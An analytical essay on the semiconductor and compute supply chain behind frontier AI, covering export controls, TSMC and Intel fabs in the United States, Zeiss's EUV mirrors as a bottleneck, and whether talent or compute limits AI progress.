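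Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, takes the opposite view on chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that powerful AI would need millions of chips and might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that well-enforced controls were the main thing that could stop China from getting that many. He thought the United States might then gain a lasting lead. In January 2026, after the American government agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei also has a commercial interest in the question.

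Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the next two or three years of AI development are decisive, the harm from selling chips to China now outweighs the benefit of a slightly lower risk of war in the 2030s. If the contest lasts 50 years, as Burja suggested in 2024, keeping China dependent matters more. Thompson's plan also needs China's cooperation, which is doubtful. When Nvidia was again allowed to sell the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Because its supply has been cut off once, China will probably keep funding its own chip production.

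### A chip zone near San Francisco

In the July 2025 notes, Burja proposes a special industrial zone near San Francisco with cheap energy, fewer regulations and government money. His second choice is Texas, near SpaceX's Starbase launch site. Fabs, data centres and AI labs would sit side by side, so people could drive between them in 15 minutes instead of flying for 15 hours. The first customers would be agencies such as the NSA and the CIA, which would buy purely American-made chips for sensitive work. Burja would also recruit foreign talent and aim to replace the chip companies of America's allies.

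In 2024 Burja had argued that the zone should be in one place. Burja said that NASA has to spend money in all 50 states to protect its budget, which is a bad way to build rockets, and feared that chipmaking would be spread out the same way. At the time, Burja suggested Virginia and thought California might be difficult to deal with.

California is a strange choice for cheap energy, because industrial users there pay about three times as much for electricity as they do in Texas. The real American chipmaking cluster is forming around Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel both have leading-edge fabs. Samsung is building near Austin, hundreds of miles from Starbase.

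Being a 15-minute drive apart would help some of these neighbours more than others. Engineers who develop a manufacturing process need to be near the fab, and TSMC keeps its main research centre beside its plants in Hsinchu. Chip designers seem to need this less, since Nvidia became the leader in chip design from an office in California while its chips were made across the Pacific. AI researchers need it least, and Moonshot, for example, trained models on machines in other countries.

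Buying chips for intelligence agencies is a sensible way to start, but the American government has tried it before. From 2004 the Pentagon paid IBM to make chips for sensitive uses in trusted American fabs. IBM's chip business still lost money, and in 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it over. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes. Intelligence agencies and the military buy too few chips to keep an advanced fab busy, so the zone would need large commercial customers almost from the beginning.

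Trying to replace allied companies could do damage, because an American fab still needs ASML's machines, German mirrors and Japanese chemicals. Those suppliers would be less helpful if Washington announced that it meant to put them out of business.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona plants are the best available test of whether America can make advanced chips at a reasonable cost. Citing Morris Chang, Burja said in 2024 that unit costs there were 50 per cent higher "no matter what they do". He concluded that the government would have to buy the output because the free market would not provide it.

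Later figures are much lower. In July 2025 Lisa Su said that AMD's chips from Arizona would cost between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan. The research firm TechInsights put the extra cost of processing a wafer below 10 per cent. Wages are a tiny part of the processing cost, and the machines, by far the largest part, cost about the same everywhere. But TSMC said in 2023 that building a fab in the United States could cost four or five times as much as in Taiwan.

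Burja's complaint about regulation has some support here. TSMC announced the first plant in May 2020 and started volume production in late 2024. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the plant took at least twice as long as one in Taiwan and that the company spent $35 million working out 18,000 rules with local experts. TSMC also blamed a shortage of skilled workers, which a looser building code would not have eased, and flew in hundreds of workers from Taiwan.

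TSMC's Arizona plant works, and its early yields were slightly better than those at similar fabs in Taiwan. This suggests that TSMC can move its skill abroad when it sends its own people. The Arizona business made a profit in 2025 after a loss the year before. It received subsidies, including $6.6 billion in grants and a large tax credit, so it is not purely a product of the free market. But its customers are private companies, and the government did not have to buy the chips.

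The weak point of TSMC's Arizona site is its low volume. TSMC planned the first fab there for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, which adds 1.4 per cent to the company's total capacity of about 17 million a year, counting old and new processes. TSMC has since raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion, and expects the site eventually to hold about 30 per cent of its capacity for two-nanometre and newer chips. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, but it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so Arizona could not have supplied a complete AI processor by itself if Taiwan had stopped shipping that month.

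### Intel after the government's investment

Burja has said very little about Intel in public. In his one pointed remark, from the 2024 interview, he asked rhetorically how Intel could make an American fab as profitable if TSMC cannot.

In April 2024 Intel ranked third among the three companies still mass-producing advanced processors and made none of the most advanced kind, according to American Affairs. In August 2025 former Intel directors warned in Fortune that the company appeared to be dropping out of advanced chipmaking, and called for American-owned, leading-edge fabs in the United States. TSMC's Arizona plants would not qualify, because TSMC and its main research centre are in Taiwan.

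Later that month the government bought about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of this was grant money that Intel had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. So the government was already paying for something close to the spy-agency chips in Burja's plan, but at an existing company and without a special zone. The deal also discourages Intel from selling its factories, because the government can buy more shares cheaply if Intel's stake in them falls below 51 per cent. Nvidia also invested $5 billion in Intel.

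Intel's position has improved a lot since then. It began volume production on its new 18A process in Arizona in late 2025. Grebe (2026), testifying to Congress for Intel, called it the only American company that both designs and makes leading-edge processors. An article reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki reports that Intel had secured partnerships with Nvidia, Tesla and Apple, and that its shares rose almost 500 per cent in a year, taking its value above $600 billion.

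Intel's share price reflects investors' hopes, but its foundry division lost about $10 billion in 2025. Almost all of the division's revenue came from making Intel's own products, so it gets little of the practice that TSMC gets from outside customers. Apple could give Intel that practice, but only by sending it large orders for important chips year after year, while TSMC is still offering to make them.

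## Late 2025 to 2026: Zeiss, scarce researchers and who can build frontier AI

In autumn 2025 Bismarck published a Brief on Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines and the lenses for its older ones. According to the Brief's public summary, all hopes of further scaling computing power depend on this one German firm. In December Bismarck named elite mathematical and computing talent as the most important input for AI progress.

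### Why finer chips depend on Zeiss

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. Engineers have little left to gain from lowering k, because they have already reached about 0.3 and the theoretical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25.

A new wavelength would require new light sources, mirrors and coatings. According to Xataka On's *German Scientists Made the Impossible Possible in the 1990s*, the engineers who developed EUV considered four wavelengths. They rejected 6.6 and 4.8 nanometres because the light-sensitive coatings were unsuitable, and 11.4 because its mirrors needed beryllium, which is toxic. That left 13.5 nanometres, whose mirrors avoid this problem by using layers of molybdenum and silicon.

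That leaves the numerical aperture, which depends on the optics. With k at 0.3, the three kinds of machine compare as follows:

| Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm | 1.35 | about 43 nm |
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | 0.33 | about 12 nm |
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | 0.55 | about 7 nm |

Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 makes features 40 per cent smaller, so up to 2.8 times as many fit in the same area. But the newer machines expose only half as large a field at a time, which is awkward for AI processors because a single die can nearly fill the older machines' field.

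Zeiss polishes the mirrors with beams of argon ions, measures the remaining flaws and corrects them. The company fits Burja's idea of a tradition of knowledge better than almost any other firm in the supply chain. It is 180 years old and describes itself as foundation-owned, which has given it unusual freedom to plan decades ahead. In 1945 American troops moved several dozen of its managers and scientists out of Jena before the Soviet army took the city. They restarted the business in Oberkochen, where Zeiss makes lithography optics today. A small group therefore carried the tradition to a new place, but the company then had half a century to build on it before EUV.

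Bismarck is right that everything depends on Zeiss, but the same is true of several other companies, such as the makers of the light source and its lasers. Zeiss credits a network of more than 1,200 European partners for EUV.

### How machines could limit the world's computing power

Finer features put more computing power on each chip, but the number of machines limits how many chips the world can make. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said he expects EUV machines to become the tightest constraint on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029.

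The industry measures data centres by the electricity they use. Patel starts with one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Making these chips takes about 55,000 wafers on a three-nanometre process, 6,000 on a five-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each three-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, and nearly all of those extra passes are for memory, at about five a wafer.

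An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so the rest is arithmetic:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That gives about 700 machines in 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if all of them were used for that.

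This limit is high. OpenAI had about two gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the limit. But Elon Musk has talked of 100 gigawatts a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. Together, these amounts come to more than 250 gigawatts a year, which exceeds the limit.

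The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Phones and ordinary computers will need some of the machines, and if they took half, the limit for AI would fall to 100 gigawatts. The limit could also be higher, because Patel deliberately ignored improvements in the machines' speed, and ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. A gigawatt of chips in 2030 should also do far more calculations than a gigawatt of Rubin chips, so a limit on gigawatts would restrict computing power less tightly.

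Whether the limit supports Burja depends on why ASML cannot make more machines. Patel gives two reasons. The first is skill. Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people on this work, all highly specialised, and Patel calls making the mirrors "quite artisanal". At 10 to 18 mirrors a machine, depending on what one counts, 70 machines a year need 700 to 1,260 mirrors. The second is that the suppliers have not really tried to make more. They have lived through several slumps, don't believe the forecasts for AI, and each orders a bit less from its own suppliers than its customers say they will need.

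Money could fix the second problem. The three and a half machines needed to make chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add just over 2 per cent to the total, so AI companies could afford to pay for new Zeiss workshops years ahead, as Intel, Samsung and TSMC paid for ASML's research in 2012. If Zeiss had that money and still could not expand in five years, that would be strong evidence that the skill is the obstacle. Its slow growth so far fits either explanation.

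The interviewer asked whether chipmakers could get around the limit by making AI chips on older processes that don't need EUV. Patel thought they might if demand became desperate enough, but warned that the chips would be much worse than their raw speed suggests. Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 20 times better than the earlier Hopper generation when both run the same Chinese models at a demanding speed. But both generations are made on essentially the same process, and the gain came from chip design, networking and software. Good engineers can therefore improve performance a great deal without any help from Zeiss.

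### TSMC runs out of capacity

In 2026 the immediate shortage was at TSMC. Its first-quarter revenue rose 35 per cent to $35.71 billion, according to Best Practice AI's *Stanford Reveals China's AI Parity, TSMC Logs Record Revenues* (2026). Patel says that when Google asked for more chips for 2026, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10 per cent. Patel pieced this together partly from data on wafer orders.

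Patel attributes Nvidia's large share of TSMC's output to Nvidia asking for capacity well before Google and Amazon did and signing orders it could not cancel, while some of its competitors' chips were running late. Jensen Huang's friendships are not part of his explanation.

Customers who could not get enough chips from TSMC started looking elsewhere. In *Challengers gain ground as chip market heats up*, Chivers (2026) reported in June that Google and the Chinese carmaker BYD were talking to Samsung, even though its manufacturing quality is lower. Any new orders could help settle why Samsung has lagged for so long. If TSMC leads mainly because it gets more practice, Samsung's yields should improve noticeably as it produces more. If Samsung fills its fabs and the gap stays the same, Burja's explanation looks better.

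### Bismarck's case for talent

The scaling hypothesis holds that AI models improve predictably when developers train larger ones on more data with more computing power. In December 2025, Bismarck argued that the hypothesis neglects the main input to AI progress, elite mathematical and computing talent.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had said something similar a few weeks before. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he said research drove progress from 2012 to 2020, scaling drove it from 2020 to 2025, and research would drive it again from 2026. His company had raised $3 billion while revealing almost nothing about its work, so investors were evidently willing to pay for talent alone. But The Decoder (2025) reported that Sutskever qualified his claim three days after the interview, saying scaling would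 keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing.

One can put rough numbers on the two inputs. Better methods let a developer get the same performance from less computing power, so

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which means efficiency improved 2.8 times a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing by 4 to 5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods therefore supplied about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute, and hardware supplied about three-fifths. By this measure, talent is a very large input, but calling it the "prime" one overstates its share.

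Even this split is too simple, because a team with poor ideas wastes its computing power, and researchers need computing power to find the better methods. Epoch AI (2025) found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. The methods also depend on the hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek shaped its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that it runs poorly on Google's chips.

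The claim about talent need not contradict Burja's July 2025 case for hardware. Burja had always treated chips as the product of scarce people, and the plan for a chip zone included recruiting foreign talent. But the two claims conflict over what a government should do first. If a shortage of researchers limits AI more than a shortage of chips, work visas and university posts would help more than fabs and cost much less. Burja has not said publicly how to divide a budget between researchers and fabs.

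Researchers' pay is some evidence that they are scarce. In 2025 Meta, which already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Yet at $50 billion a gigawatt, a hundred packages of $100 million would cost only as much as a fifth of a gigawatt of data centre, so even at record pay, researchers are a small part of the total cost.

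### Mistral, Moonshot and Microsoft

In a series called "AI 2026", Bismarck judged which companies could build frontier AI. It treated a shortage of computing power as a serious handicap, which is somewhat at odds with the claim about talent. Bismarck thought that this shortage was holding back Mistral, the leading French developer, and that Moonshot in China was competing through better algorithms and Microsoft through its data centres. By June 2026 Bismarck had also published its Brief on Meta.

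**Mistral** had well-regarded researchers but far fewer chips than its American competitors. In June 2025 it announced its own computing infrastructure in *Mistral Compute* (2025), offering it for other organisations to build on and arguing that two or three powerful companies should not own all such infrastructure. That September ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, but this gave Mistral no special access to chips, since ASML only makes the machines used to produce them. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* describes Mistral's infrastructure business as a pivot towards cloud services, especially for European governments and companies that want AI under local control. A developer held back only by a lack of computing power would presumably have kept all of its new capacity for training. Mistral may also have lacked the revenue to pay for very large training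 runs, or doubted that they would be profitable.

**Moonshot.** Its Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, is the best example of algorithms making up for hardware. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters in use at once, times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. For Kimi K2 that gives

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

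Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model a year earlier, nearly 13 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2, yet Kimi K2 was clearly better at programming. Kimi K2 needed fewer calculations partly because of a training method called Muon, which Moonshot found needed about half the computing power of the standard one. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, had published Muon in 2024, and Moonshot worked out how to use it on very large models. Researchers can learn a good algorithm from a blog post written on the other side of the Pacific. This is an important difference from chipmaking, where Zeiss's competitors have had decades to learn how to polish mirrors and still can't match it.

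Moonshot also still needs American chips, as its reported fear of losing rented ones abroad makes clear.

Microsoft's data centres gave it an early position in AI, and its rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032 let it sell frontier AI without building any. But as of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Microsoft has had more computing power than Anthropic for years, so this supports Bismarck's view that hardware is not enough without the right people.

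### How far behind are Chinese models?

China is a larger test because it has many excellent mathematicians and engineers but much less computing power than the United States. If talent were the main input, Chinese models should be close to the best.

Chinese models are fairly close to American ones, despite Chinese companies' large disadvantage in hardware. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that China had nearly erased the American lead in model performance, as Best Practice AI reported in April. Patel thought the newest American models had pulled away a little by March. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models.

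But Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, which lets them benefit indirectly from American computing power. Patel expects distillation to become harder because American companies increasingly sell finished work, such as a piece of software, and hide the reasoning that led to it. This leaves competitors less to learn from.

The next two years should be more informative, because the difference in computing power is growing. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about ten gigawatts each by the end of 2027, and saw no Chinese lab growing nearly as fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year. The podcast's host went further in August, writing in *Dylan Patel* (Patel 2026) that the two companies were on track to control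 most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. If Chinese models are still only months behind in 2028, Bismarck will have a much stronger case.

### When AI does the research

Bismarck's claim assumes that elite talent stays scarce, and AI is starting to change that. Mathematics is half of the talent Bismarck had in mind, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how researchers first tested AI on problems with known solutions to see whether it worked. By 2024 they were moving on to new problems, and the magazine calls the summer of 2025 an inflection point.

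The same could happen to AI research. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), many forecasts of explosive growth, including Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's, rely on AI automating research and development. AI companies might suddenly clear the last obstacles to this automation and then advance very quickly. Epoch also considers a slower course, in which AI changes society over years or decades as more organisations adopt it.

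A simple example with assumed numbers shows how much would depend on the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and that handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. With a success rate of p, the expected time is

0.5 + (1 − p) × 3 hours

If agents succeeded a quarter of the time, this would come to 2.75 hours, which is hardly worth the trouble. If they succeeded half the time, it would be 2 hours, a saving of a third. Researchers would save a smaller share of their total working time if they kept the hardest tasks for themselves.

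A company can't produce another thousand elite mathematicians at any price, but it can run more agents if it has more chips. Computing power therefore substitutes for scarce researchers to the extent that agents can do their work.

For a while this could make the best researchers more valuable. If agents did nine-tenths of the work instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining tenth. That tenth would probably include choosing which problems to work on and noticing when a result is wrong, which is where exceptional people matter most. Their scarcity would keep mattering until agents could do those things too.

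The agents would also compete with their own experiments for chips. A lab that doubled its number of agents without adding computing power would get more ideas than it could test. Automating research would therefore increase the demand for chips, and for the machines and mirrors needed to make them. Agents might help Zeiss design mirrors or find flaws in them, but the company would still need workshops and people who know how to polish the glass. The shortage at Zeiss looks likely to last longer than the shortage of researchers, which Bismarck also described in late 2025.
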